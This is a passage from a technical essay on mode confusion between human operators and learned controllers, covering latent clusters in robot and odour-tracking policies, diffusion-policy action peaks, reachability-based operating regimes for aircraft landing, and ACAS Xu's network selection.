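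This is closer to the kind of mode that matters for mode confusion. Two agents can both smell nothing but fly differently, because one lost the odour half a second ago and the other two seconds ago. Singh and colleagues also measured how much the past matters by training a program to predict which of six kinds of movement an agent would make next. Given only the current readings, the program was right 49% to 74% of the time, depending on the agent. Adding four quantities they had found in the network's activity, including the time since the last odour, raised its accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points.

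However, Singh and colleagues set the time limits between the three labels by visual inspection, not with a clustering program. The limit for "lost" ranged from 1.0 to 1.52 seconds across the five agents, and the patterns of activity overlap. The gain in prediction came from the four continuous quantities, and Singh and colleagues did not measure how much of it would remain if the three labels replaced them.

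### A robot that closes its hand when paused

Robot policies can have recognisable phases too. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied MolmoBot, a VLA that picks up objects and moves them. It found that activity in the part of the model that generates actions forms separate clusters for reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. The researchers then held the simulated arm still for several actions. When they did this during reaching, the activity moved towards the grasping cluster, and the share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. When they did it during placing, that share fell by 68 points, so the gripper tended to open.

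MolmoBot does not receive its own previous actions, so it has no record of which phase it was in. The researchers suggest that arms in the training demonstrations stop moving when the gripper opens or closes, and that the network therefore learned to associate a motionless arm with the start of the next phase. An operator who pauses such a robot while it is reaching would probably expect it to resume reaching, but it could instead close its gripper on nothing. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a cluster that could help predict an automation surprise, although no operator took part.

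Failure may also have its own region. *SAFE* (2025) describes a "failure zone" that VLAs' internal activity enters when a task goes wrong, even across tasks with different objects and instructions. In one run, the activity entered the zone after the robot dropped a pot. An operator can see a dropped pot, so the zone would be most useful if the activity entered it before anything had visibly gone wrong.

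### A graded record of recent errors

Some quantities in a network's memory have no natural divisions. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) studied a small version of DreamerV3, a system built around a world model, which is a network that learns to predict what it will observe next. The model's memory is a list of 256 numbers. Aadithiyan asked whether the list records how inaccurate recent predictions have been, although training doesn't require it to. Aadithiyan calls a run of bad predictions "confusion", which is unrelated to an operator's mode confusion.

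Aadithiyan trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, to detect when the model's surprise at an observation was above its median. To test whether the probe picked up more than present surprise, Aadithiyan compared two groups of states with matching surprise but a ninefold difference in the model's error in reconstructing the observation. On cartpole, a task in which a cart must swing a pole upright, the probe ranked a random high-error state above a random low-error state 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement among five separately trained models, a standard measure of uncertainty, did so 55% of the time.

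A simple formula accounts for 80% of the variation in the probe's output:

*C*ₜ = *s*ₜ + 0.95 *s*ₜ₋₁ + 0.95² *s*ₜ₋₂ + …

where *s* is 1 for a step with above-median surprise and 0 otherwise. The probe's output is thus roughly a count of recent surprises in which older ones matter less. Present surprise alone accounts for only 52%.

Aadithiyan then erased the probe's direction from the memory's 256 numbers, which changed the probe's output by −0.586. Erasing each of 50 random directions changed it by 0.001 on average. Replacing the value along the probe's direction with one from another real state changed the output by −0.761. A large difference from random directions is expected, because the probe measures the direction that Aadithiyan edited, and a random direction in 256 dimensions barely overlaps with it. Half of the effect remained ten steps later, which is more informative because it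 shows that the memory carries the signal forward.

There is little evidence that the signal affects behaviour. Aadithiyan repeated the edits on five separately trained models, and they did not clearly change the accuracy of the next prediction in any of them. The edits did change a decision about whether to check a real observation in three of the five, but Aadithiyan had defined that decision as a threshold on the probe's own output. The actions in these tests came from a random policy, so the edits could not have changed any trained behaviour.

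The results also varied by task. On the matched comparison, the probe scored 0.62 to 0.67 for a two-jointed arm but only 0.32 to 0.40, worse than guessing, for a pendulum. The formula fitted the pendulum well (86%) and the arm poorly (26%). Aadithiyan attributes the pendulum's low score to the comparison itself, because the pendulum's matched states with large reconstruction errors had slightly fewer recent surprises. For deciding when to check a real observation, the probe reliably outperformed the previous step's surprise only on the arm.

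Even if the signal were reliable, it would not be a mode as it stands. *C* ranges from 0 to almost 20. Starting from zero, it reaches 20(1 − 0.95ⁿ) after *n* surprising steps in a row, so it passes 10 at the fourteenth step, but nothing else happens at that step. Calling every value above 10 "confused" would be as arbitrary as separating wheelchair speeds of 79.9 and 80.1.

A graded variable separates modes if behaviour changes sharply at some value. If a controller stopped and asked for help whenever *C* passed 10, it would have two modes, as the MD-88's threshold for "near" separates a climb from a capture. If behaviour changes gradually, a gauge would give the operator more information than a mode name. The odour-tracking agents fall in between, because the time since the last odour is graded but surging towards the source and flying in spirals are plainly different. An analyst can settle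 such cases by plotting the behaviour against the variable and looking for a jump.

### Checking a cluster

A clustering program will usually divide data even when the data has no gaps. Cutting an evenly filled line in half gives two "clusters" with a mean silhouette score of about 0.63, much higher than any of GR00T's. These scores aren't directly comparable, because silhouette scores tend to be lower in spaces with many dimensions, but the example shows why a score has to be judged against similar data without structure. An analyst can generate random points with the same overall spread as the recordings and put them through the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. The analyst can also test an untrained network of the same shape on the same observations. Images from 24 different tasks would probably form groups in almost any network, and those groups would reflect the tasks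 rather than what the network learned.

Repeating the analysis on the same network with new recordings tests whether the clusters are stable. Training new networks from different random seeds shows whether an operator's knowledge of one controller will carry over to a retrained one. The result held in four of five odour-tracking networks, which is encouraging for carry-over, but Singh and colleagues had picked those five as the best performers out of 14.

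A test of whether a cluster is predictive has to compare it with what the operator can already see. *EmboEagle* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot that has to decide when to call on a slower planning model. Predicting the need for a call from the written instruction and current camera image scored 0.925, on the same scale as Aadithiyan's probe. Predicting it from the instruction and the change in the network's latent state over the last few actions scored 0.980. But the change covers two moments and the image only one, which may explain some of the advantage. A fairer test would give both predictors the same stretch of history.

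Finally, if a cluster is part of how the controller works, moving the latent state from one cluster to another should change the behaviour to match. The most dramatic result comes from Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded a VLA's activity during one task and inserted it while the robot faced a different scene with different instructions. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. In trials on a real arm, they moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording, and the arm still went to the block's old position in all 50 trials. However, they overwrote the activity at every time step, in layers close to the output, which is close to replaying the recorded movements. The results show that those layers drive the arm but don't identify any cluster as a mode.

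Smaller edits are more selective, and they need to be compared with random edits. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, grouped key moments of robot tasks into events such as grasps and releases, then looked for features of the network's activity that changed at those events. In a VLA called OpenVLA, switching off one such feature at a time lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off random features made no real difference. In the action-producing part of π0.5, switching off the chosen features cut success from 96.4% to between 0% and 15.2%. But switching off features chosen only for being highly active reduced success at least as much, and the drops were nearly the same on tasks other than the one a feature came from. The edits disrupted something the robot needs for many tasks,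 but they don't show that it switched from one way of behaving to another.

An edit can even have the opposite effect from the one expected. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the researchers altered MolmoBot's internal record of its wrist angle, and the wrist turned the other way because the network treated the edited angle as the wrist's current position and corrected for it. But editing the activity behind the gripper command opened or closed the gripper directly. An analyst therefore has to check the direction of a change in behaviour as well as whether one occurs.

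A memoryless policy recomputes its latent state from each new observation, so a single edit to that state disappears at the next step unless it has already moved the robot. An edit can last longer in a policy with memory, which makes networks like the odour trackers especially suitable for an experiment that starts two simulations from the same physical state with different memories.

### Action peaks are options

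The other sense of "modes" in machine-learning papers is action peaks, the separate likely choices in a policy's output. Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a post, and the people who demonstrated the task steered left of the post about as often as right. A policy that averaged their steering would drive into the post. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates a similar failure with goals placed symmetrically around an agent. A policy with a single peak averaged the opposing directions and hardly moved.

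A diffusion policy can avoid this. It starts from random numbers, called noise, and refines them over several steps into an action or a short sequence of actions. Some noise leads to a left turn and some to a right turn. The two peaks are options the robot has before it acts, whereas an automation mode is a condition the system is already in, which affects what it does next.

Even when the demonstrations have two peaks, a trained policy may almost always choose the same one. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained diffusion policies to rotate a T-shaped block, with equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise examples in every training batch. In all ten training runs, the policy turned the block in one direction almost every time, but the direction varied from run to run. An operator would soon learn which direction to expect from one of these policies, and might then be surprised by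 a retrained version that turns the block the other way.

Behaviour can also split at random when the action distribution has only one peak. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) gives a constructed example in which each action is drawn from a single-peaked distribution, yet 128 runs from the same starting point pass an obstacle on different sides, because small random deviations early on grow into different routes. Counting peaks is therefore a poor way to find where an operator might be surprised.

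### When a random choice becomes a hidden branch

The operator's task determines whether passing the post on the left and passing it on the right are different modes. They are the same mode if the operator only needs the robot to get past the post, but different modes if someone is standing on the left.

Before the draw, the robot could go left or right. An operator who expects either is not confused in Bredereke and Lankenau's sense, because the operator's mental model allows both. After the draw, the side may be settled while the robot still looks the same. During that time the branch is hidden, and an operator who assumes "left" may be wrong and unable to notice. How long the branch stays hidden depends on how the policy stores the choice.

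| When the policy draws | What settles the side | How long the branch stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At every step | The robot's position, once it is clearly off centre | Hardly at all |
| Once for each sequence of actions | The rest of the sequence | Until the robot turns, or the sequence ends |
| Once for the whole run | A stored choice | Until the robot turns, which may be much later |

Many robot policies generate a sequence of actions at a time. The policies in *ElevateHead* (2026) produce ten actions before running the network again. At ten actions per second, a choice could stay hidden for up to a second, which is ten times the interval between the mode change and the MD-88 captain's turning the wheel.

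The policy may also switch sides when it draws new noise for the next sequence. *SEAM* (2026) identifies this as a cause of inconsistent movement in VLAs, for example when an object can be grasped from above or from the side. A robot that has started to the left is more likely to continue left, so three sequences in a row usually agree more often than the quarter of the time expected from independent coin tosses. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a policy that can represent several strategies can still switch between them partway through. To an operator, such a switch resembles the MD-88's automatic change to ALT CAP.

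*ElevateHead* prevents the switching by having the controller choose once, at a point where the demonstrations divide, and keep that choice until the end of the run. However, the choice can then stay settled but invisible for longer. The stored choice works much like `capture_armed`, and the designer can display it. The designer can also display the choice for policies that draw one sequence at a time, because the controller computes the whole sequence before the robot starts to move. A program would have to sort each sequence into "left" or "right", so someone must first decide that the side matters.

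## Operating regimes defined by where the system ends up

The operator's task determines a short list of outcomes, such as the robot passing the post on the left, passing it on the right or hitting it. All the starting states from which the closed loop reaches the same outcome form one operating regime. Once someone has decided that the side matters, an analyst can sort states into these regimes without looking inside the controller, because the regimes depend only on how the controller and the physical system behave together.

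### One formula and three outcomes

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Its offset *y* is its distance to the right of the obstacle's centre, with negative values to the left. The policy steers away from the centre with a sideways speed of

d*y*/d*t* = 0.5*y*

The vehicle reaches the obstacle after four seconds, and by then its offset has grown by a factor of *e*² ≈ 7.4. If it needs an offset of 1.5 metres to clear the obstacle, it must start at least 1.5/7.4 ≈ 0.2 metres from the centre line.

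| Starting offset | Offset at the obstacle | Regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 m to the left | 3.69 m to the left | Passes left |
| 0.19 m to the right | 1.40 m to the right | Collides |
| 0.21 m to the right | 1.55 m to the right | Passes right |

This policy is a single linear law, so it has only one linear region, but it has three regimes. The lane-keeping controller had three laws but only one regime, because all three laws brought the car back to the centre.

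The border between regimes lies at an offset of 1.5 exp(−*d*/20), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. This offset is 0.2 metres at a distance of 40 metres and 0.91 metres at a distance of 10. A vehicle that starts outside the border stays outside it, because the border widens at the same rate as the vehicle's offset. More generally, every state along a run of a closed loop without randomness leads to the same ending, so only something from outside, such as a gust of wind or an operator's command, can change the regime.

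Under this definition, when the autopilot in the MD-88 incident switched to ALT CAP, its declared mode changed but its regime did not, because the aircraft was still going to level off at 5,000 feet. The regime changed a tenth of a second later, when the captain turned the wheel.

An operator therefore needs to know what an action will do as well as what will happen without it. Suppose the operator presses a button at a distance of 40 metres, and this shifts the vehicle 0.3 metres to the right.

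| Offset before the press | Outcome without the press | Outcome with the press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 0.5 m left | Passes left | Passes left |
| 0.2 to 0.5 m left | Passes left | Collides |
| 0.1 to 0.2 m left | Collides | Collides |
| 0.1 m left to 0.2 m right | Collides | Passes right |
| More than 0.2 m right | Passes right | Passes right |

The button splits three regimes into five. An operator who thinks a small shift is harmless whenever the vehicle is going to miss the obstacle is wrong in the second row. For divergence analysis, the five regimes are the machine's states and the button press is an event.

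### Yellow lights and abandoned landings

Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) turned this kind of splitting into a general method in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*. In their simpler example, a driver is approaching an intersection when the traffic light turns yellow. The light stays yellow for four seconds and the intersection is 10 metres long. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and can then brake at 4 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² up to 24 m/s.

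With these numbers, a car travelling at 24 m/s needs 108 metres to stop, including the distance it covers during the driver's reaction time. But it can clear the intersection before the red light only if it is within 86 metres. Between 86 and 108 metres, the driver will run the red light whatever they do. At 10 m/s, the car can stop from 27.5 metres or more and get through from about 36 metres or less, so between those distances either choice works. The combinations of speed and distance fall into four regions: brake, accelerate, either, and neither. Oishi and colleagues used these regions to design a dashboard display with five messages, including "Accelerate or Brake" and "Unsafe".

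Their main example is an airliner landing on autopilot, which the group had first analysed with Asaf Degani in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (2002). Just before touchdown, the autopilot performs a flare, which slows the descent. Until the wheels touch, the pilot may have to abandon the landing and climb away, for example because of debris on the runway. Pilots call this a go-around and start it with a dedicated lever. The pilot needs to know whether the landing will be safe and whether a go-around would be.

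An aircraft can be safe in its current mode but unsafe after a switch to another. In the 2002 model, the flare is safe at speeds from about 56 to 87 metres per second. Starting a go-around partly retracts the flaps, which raises the minimum speed to about 64 metres per second. An aircraft flaring at 60 metres per second may therefore be about to land safely, but it would be too slow as soon as the pilot started a go-around.

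To find all such states, the researchers used reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach from given states or, run backwards, the states that can lead to a given result. Their aircraft model has three variables (speed, flight-path angle and altitude), and the autopilot controls the thrust and the angle of attack. The researchers define safety by setting limits on the variables. At touchdown, for instance, the aircraft must not descend faster than 1.83 metres per second, or it could damage the landing gear.

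The calculation uses a function *J*(*x*), the safety margin in state *x*, which is positive inside the limits and negative outside them. It starts with this margin at *t* = 0 and works backwards in time with the equation

∂*J*/∂*t* + min(0, maxᵤ ∂*J*/∂*x* · *f*(*x*, *u*)) = 0

where *f* gives the aircraft's motion under control *u*. The maximum is the fastest rate at which any control can increase the margin. If even the best control can't stop the margin from shrinking, *J* falls as the calculation goes further back. The minimum with zero means that an aircraft gets no credit for recovering after it has broken a limit. The states where *J* never becomes negative form the safe set.

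The researchers calculated one safe set for landing and another for going around. The overlap contains the states from which both maneuvers are safe. To turn the sets into discrete states, they recorded whether the aircraft was inside, on the border of, or outside each set. With three possibilities for each set, every autopilot mode has nine regions.

Oishi and colleagues then modelled the pilot's display as a second state machine, whose states are the indications the pilot sees, and combined the two machines using Degani and Heymann's method. A display that gives only the name of the mode fails this check because it reads the same in the flare whether or not a go-around would be safe. Moving the lever therefore has two possible results that the pilot can't tell apart. They write that the aircraft's behaviour could then be "nondeterministic or unpredictable" from the pilot's point of view.

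The 2008 version is more realistic, because the pilot can change the flaps and raise the landing gear in any order. The region for a safe go-around is considerably larger as a result, because the pilot can wait for the aircraft to gain speed before retracting the flaps. The safe region in the earlier analysis was too small because of an assumption about what the pilot would do, not because of the aircraft. The new model produced 111 discrete states, which Oishi and colleagues reduced to a display that crosses out any action leading to an unsafe state. They report that the method predicted problems between pilots and automation in tests in a commercial flight simulator. They don't say how many tests they ran or what the problems were, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

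### When the pilot and the autopilot both steer

In the landing example, the pilot's only actions are separate events such as moving a lever. When a pilot and an autopilot act continuously on the same control, the declared mode can be a poor guide to the outcome. In 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally triggered an automatic go-around. They pushed the nose down to continue the landing, while the automation moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose up. When they abandoned the landing and pulled up by hand to go around, their command added to the stabiliser's nose-up setting, and the aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled.

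Matni and Oishi modelled this in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control* (2008) with two versions of manual flight, one with the stabiliser in its normal position and one with it out of that position. The pilot can give the same range of commands in both, but some commands that are safe in the first are unsafe in the second. To the crew, both were manual flight. The model's mode logic comes from public data on the A300, but its aerodynamic figures are those of a DC-8, so it illustrates how such an accident can happen but does not precisely reconstruct this one.

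To describe shared control, they calculated a safe set three times, each time with a different assumption about the pilot. In "safe" states, the aircraft stays within its limits even if the pilot works against the automation. In "marginally safe" states, it stays within them if the pilot leaves the controls alone. In "recoverably safe" states, it can stay within them only if the pilot helps.

A follow-up, *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control* (2009), includes an example that can be checked by hand. An object is at position 4, moving outwards at speed 3, and must not pass position 5. The automation slows it at a rate of 3, and a person can add up to 3 to that rate or subtract up to 3 from it. If the person does nothing, the object stops at 5.5, past the limit. If the person pushes outwards with a force of 2, it stops at 8.5. If the person brakes fully, it stops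 at 4.75. The starting state is therefore recoverably safe, and a display should prompt the person to brake.

These levels work without declared modes, because Matni and Oishi derived them from a system that changes only continuously. But they depend on how strongly the analyst assumes a person might act against the automation. For the aircraft, the "safe" level assumes that the pilot uses no more than a quarter of the range of commands against the automation. If the analyst assumed the pilot might use the full range against it, the earlier landing example would have no safe landings.

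### What a policy will do and what it could do

The safe sets for landing contain every state from which some choice of thrust and angle of attack will keep the aircraft within its limits. Oishi and colleagues assume that the autopilot makes that choice whenever the aircraft reaches the border of the set, but a trained policy might not. For example, a vehicle 0.1 metres to the right of an obstacle's centre could avoid it by moving sideways at a steady 0.35 metres per second, but the policy starts at 0.05 metres per second and hits the obstacle.

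To find the regimes of a particular policy π that observes the full state, the analyst replaces the best control with the policy's own:

∂*J*/∂*t* + min(0, ∂*J*/∂*x* · *f*(*x*, π(*x*))) = 0

The original calculation is still useful. If a state is outside the policy's safe set but inside the safe set for the best control, the policy will fail if left in control, but someone who takes over in time may be able to prevent the failure. An operator would want a warning in those states.

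If the policy has memory, the starting state must also include the memory *h*. If the policy chooses actions at random, each state has a probability for each outcome, and the analyst has to choose a cut-off, such as labelling a state "will pass right" only if that outcome is at least 99% likely.

### Boxes and grids

For most networks, nobody can solve the equation by hand. One alternative is to follow a box of starting states all at once. At each step, a program calculates bounds on the commands the network can output anywhere in the box, then bounds on where those commands can take the system. The bounds may be too wide, but they must include every real run that starts in the box.

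In the obstacle example, starting offsets of 0.25 to 0.30 metres lead to final offsets of 1.85 to 2.22 metres, so every vehicle in that box passes right. Starting offsets of 0.15 to 0.25 metres lead to final offsets of 1.11 to 1.85 metres, so some vehicles in that box collide and others pass right. The program splits this box in half and finds that every vehicle between 0.15 and 0.20 metres collides, but the other half still contains both outcomes. Further splitting can make the undecided part as narrow as the analyst likes, but it takes more calculation. The result is a map that labels each box as proved left, proved right, proved collision or undecided.

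A grid abstraction instead divides the whole state space into cells and records which cells can follow each one. This gives a finite-state machine that a model checker can search, but it doesn't record the exact position within a cell. Suppose the cells in the obstacle example are 0.1 metres wide and the time step is half a second, during which an offset grows by 28%. A vehicle between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the centre may still be in the same cell after one step, so the machine allows a run that stays in that cell for all eight steps and ends in a collision. No real vehicle does this, because its offset keeps growing. Like Rushby's loose rules for the autopilot, the grid can cause false alarms but can't miss a real collision, provided that each cell's list of successors is complete.

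Some grid methods take a shortcut that loses this guarantee for the original network. *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) runs the network only at the centre of each cell and uses that action for the whole cell. With cells half a metre wide and one centred on the obstacle, every vehicle within 0.25 metres of the centre line would go straight ahead and collide. The original policy would steer a vehicle that starts at 0.24 metres safely past. This shortcut suits NNSynth's purpose, which is to build a new controller with the network as a guide. The program also considers actions close to the network's and picks those most likely to meet the specification. The guarantee then applies to the new controller, as with the extracted state machines that replaced the policies they came from.

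### How far the calculations reach

The main obstacle is the number of variables. For the three-variable landing model, Oishi and colleagues' calculations took under an hour on a coarse grid and up to a day on a fine one. Bayen and colleagues (2007), who analysed landings of a DC-9, could calculate such sets quickly for up to four variables. Computers are much faster now, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points, four need 100 million, and six need a trillion, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only one or two more variables in the same time. A drone's position, orientation and rates of motion make twelve variables, and a policy with 64 memory units would add 64 more.

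Sun and Shoukry report speed-ups of more than 50 or even 100 times on systems with many variables. This comes mostly from considering fewer actions in each cell, but the number of cells still multiplies with each added variable.

Following boxes avoids a grid over the whole space, but it works less well for large networks and long runs. In a ReLU network, some units may be on in one part of a box and off in another. The program must either use looser bounds or treat the two parts separately, and 20 such units can produce up to about a million cases. Errors also grow with time if the system pushes states apart. In the obstacle example, an uncertainty of one centimetre becomes 7.4 centimetres after four seconds and 55 after eight. This is one reason a proof about a network controller often covers only a small group of starting states over a short run. Each of Verisig's proofs for Mountain Car,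 for example, covered one such group.

A third approach avoids following runs altogether. The 2026 survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* covers certificate functions, which include barrier functions. A barrier function is a formula whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones, and which no run can take from the safe sign to the unsafe one. For the obstacle, such a formula is

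*B*(*d*, *y*) = |*y*| − 1.5 exp(−*d*/20)

Both terms grow at the same rate as the vehicle approaches, so *B* never changes sign. A vehicle with a positive *B* will clear the obstacle, and one line of algebra proves this for every starting state. Such a simple formula rarely exists for a trained network. Researchers can train a second network to act as the barrier, but they must then prove that it has the required property everywhere, which is another verification problem.

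An analyst who cannot obtain a proof can still search for bad runs. The survey calls this falsification and distinguishes it from verification because a search that finds no bad runs does not guarantee that none exist. If the simulator is accurate, a single simulated run settles the outcome for its own starting state, but it does not show where the border lies between that state and the next one tested.

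### Choosing outcomes and drawing borders

Someone still has to choose the outcomes, as with any list of questions about the task. Matni and Oishi acknowledge that the designer decides how many modes their method produces. But the choice need not be arbitrary. For the landing aircraft, the limits came from stall speeds, structural limits and the angle at which the tail would strike the runway. The main risk is an incomplete list. If the only outcomes are "clears the obstacle" and "collides", the analysis won't show that an operator expected the vehicle to pass on the other side.

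The wording of an outcome also needs care, because "will level off" could mean within ten seconds or within an hour. The survey describes temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, which removes this ambiguity with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An analyst can use it to require that the vehicle stay clear of the obstacle until it has passed. Signal temporal logic, a version of this notation, adds time limits and measures by how much a run meets or misses the requirement. A vehicle that starts 0.21 metres from the centre meets the obstacle requirement by five centimetres, while one that starts at 0.19 metres misses it by ten.

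This measurement helps with another objection, that the borders between regimes may be too intricate for anyone to use. A pendulum swinging above three magnets, for example, eventually comes to rest over one of them, but at many starting points a tiny shift changes which one. A learned controller in a complicated setting might behave similarly. Even a simple border is hard to use if the operator can't see which side the vehicle is on, and few people could tell 0.19 metres from 0.21 at a distance.

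An analyst can respond by adding a warning regime for uncertain outcomes. If "passes right" requires a final offset of at least 2 metres instead of 1.5, a vehicle must start beyond 0.27 metres to qualify, and vehicles that start between 0.20 and 0.27 metres fall in the warning regime. The operator can rely on the other regimes if the warning regime covers only a thin strip, but if it covers most of the states in which the controller operates, the regimes fail the test of being predictive. That result would still be useful, because it would show that an operator could not predict how the controller's runs will end from any short list of modes.

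Retraining also moves the borders. If a new version of the policy steers at 0.55*y* instead of 0.5*y*, the collision regime shrinks from 0.20 to 0.17 metres on each side. The analyst then has to recalculate the borders, but the operator can keep the same three regimes in mind, which is a clear advantage over clusters or extracted states.

### Cameras and crosswinds

All these calculations require knowing what the policy observes in each state. That is easy if the observation is a speed or an altitude, but a camera image also depends on light, weather and whatever is in view, and no equation gives the pixels for every position. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) deals with this for a self-flying air taxi by combining reachable sets with a photorealistic simulator that reproduces terrain, weather and sensor behaviour. The researchers then checked the sets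 by testing the landing system in many simulated scenarios. Their conclusions can be reliable only to the extent that the simulated images resemble real ones.

Another reply is to limit the error in the camera-based estimate instead of modelling the image. Suppose the obstacle policy uses a camera to estimate the vehicle's offset from the centre, with an error of at most 10 centimetres. Vehicles that start more than 0.29 metres from the centre then always get past, and those within 0.12 metres always collide. Between these distances, the outcome depends on the errors. This proof needs no model of the camera, but the 10-centimetre limit has to come from tests. If glare from a low sun causes a larger error, the proof no longer applies. The method also suits only controllers that use the camera to estimate a few recognisable quantities. A network that turns images directly into steering commands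 may contain no estimate of the offset.

Regimes also shift with the environment. A crosswind that pushes the vehicle to the right at 0.1 metres per second moves the collision regime to between 0.38 metres left of the centre and 0.03 metres right of it. A vehicle that starts 0.25 metres left of the centre would pass safely in still air but collides in this wind. The mode label should change too, although someone could object to a mode that depends on the weather, because the operator now has a vehicle with different prospects. An unchanged label would be misleading, as "manual" was at Nagoya.

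The analyst can add the wind as another variable, which makes the calculation larger but gives exact borders for each wind speed. The operator or the display then needs a wind reading. Alternatively, the analyst can assume only that the wind pushes the vehicle at up to 0.1 metres per second in either direction. The analysis then guarantees that a vehicle gets past only if it starts at least 0.38 metres from the centre, nearly twice the distance needed in still air. The guarantee does not cover stronger winds. Bayen and colleagues attach the same condition to their DC-9 landings, where the proofs of safety hold "only within the limits of this model".

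## Learned controllers with declared modes

An analyst has to calculate a controller's regimes, but many learned controllers also contain discrete variables that engineers declared and named, like `pitch_mode` in the MD-88. For example, a program may choose among several networks, or one network may pass the name of a task to another. The analyst can read these variables without clustering or extraction. But each name refers to a learned part whose behavior nobody has fully specified.

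### How ACAS Xu chooses among 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). Its designers scored each advisory in a huge number of situations and stored the scores in a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Even after they cut it to about 120 million situations, the table was more than two gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space.

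*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses a version of ACAS Xu that has 45 networks and runs one at a time. The program selects the network using the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and τ, the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine listed values from 0 to 100. If the last advisory was strong right and five seconds remain, the program runs the network for that pair. It gives the network the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and issues the advisory with the best score. That advisory then helps to select the network for the next second. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, τ stays at zero and the program needs only five of the networks.

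Julian and colleagues included the previous advisory so that successive advisories would be consistent. The previous advisory gives the controller a memory with five named values, instead of the unlabelled numbers in *h*. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* therefore describes the state of the closed loop as the physical state plus the current command. The selection on its own is a state machine with 45 states, which is small enough for Rushby's kind of search.

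### What the pilot sees and hears

Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020), in *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)*, tested ACAS Xu with 16 active-duty pilots of unmanned aircraft in a NASA simulation. The pilots watched traffic on a display and heard commands such as "Turn Right", spoken twice. They received a target heading instead of a turn rate. The software filled in the heading, and the pilots clicked "Send" to confirm it.

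In early trials the target heading sometimes changed every second, so the researchers limited changes to one every five seconds and did not have new headings read aloud. Pilots still received four or five headings per horizontal advisory on average. They complied with 88% to 98% of first headings but only 51% of later ones. *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020), the published account of the study, also reports this drop.

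Whether the pilots' expectations diverged from the system's behavior depends on how the analyst defines the classes. If only the direction of the turn matters, most of these pilots were right, and some explained that they were already heading that way. A pilot who missed an update was wrong only if the classes distinguish exact headings. Pilots often ignored updates on purpose, so 51% compliance doesn't mean that the other 49% of updates caused mode confusion. Monk and colleagues don't mention neural networks, so their results concern what pilots must do to follow the advisories, not errors in the networks.

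The same study found a clearer mismatch in ordinary display software. ACAS Xu calculated which vertical speeds were safe, and the control station converted them into altitudes without considering how fast the aircraft could climb. As a result, the display showed some altitudes as safe that the aircraft could reach safely only by climbing faster than its normal rate. In nine cases, pilots had an early warning of an aircraft that was broadcasting its position but still came too close to it. This misleading altitude guidance accounted for six of them. An analyst could find such a fault by comparing the display with the machine, without any knowledge of a network.

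### What a model of the selection can find

An analyst can model only the selection and allow every network to issue any advisory at any time. Like Rushby's loose rules, this model includes everything the real selection can do, so whatever the analyst proves about it holds for any network weights.

VerticalCAS is a related research system that advises pilots to climb or descend. According to *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), the system's previous advisory limits which advisories it can give next. For example, it cannot order a strong climb immediately after a "clear of conflict" advisory, because the sequence could confuse pilots. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe a selection step that excludes forbidden advisories before it compares scores. Because this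 step enforces the rules, a pilot who relies on them will be right no matter how poorly the networks approximate the table.

The model also shows when the controller changes networks without any action by the pilot. In Bak and Tran's simulations, the program uses the network for the listed value nearest to τ. During a countdown from 75 seconds, it therefore changes networks at about 70, 55, 35 and 15 seconds, and several more times near the end. In one of their published runs, the advisory changes only twice, from clear of conflict to weak right at 70 seconds and then to strong right at 7 seconds. Both changes come just as the program changes networks. In the second before the first change, the other aircraft came only 3% closer and its bearing barely moved, so a pilot watching it would have had little reason to expect a new advisory.

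These look like Leveson's indirect mode changes, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the new network caused them. An analyst could check by giving the same readings to the old network.

For many other expectations, the loose model can't show whether a reported divergence would occur in flight. A pilot may expect a right turn to continue until the conflict is over. The model allows strong left one second after strong right, so the search reports a divergence, but the weights determine whether this ever happens. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports inputs for which one of the 45 networks chose strong left when strong right was correct. ACAS Xu experts considered them borderline cases of little importance. A model of the selection doesn't show whether such cases are rare or common.

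### A correct label during a collision

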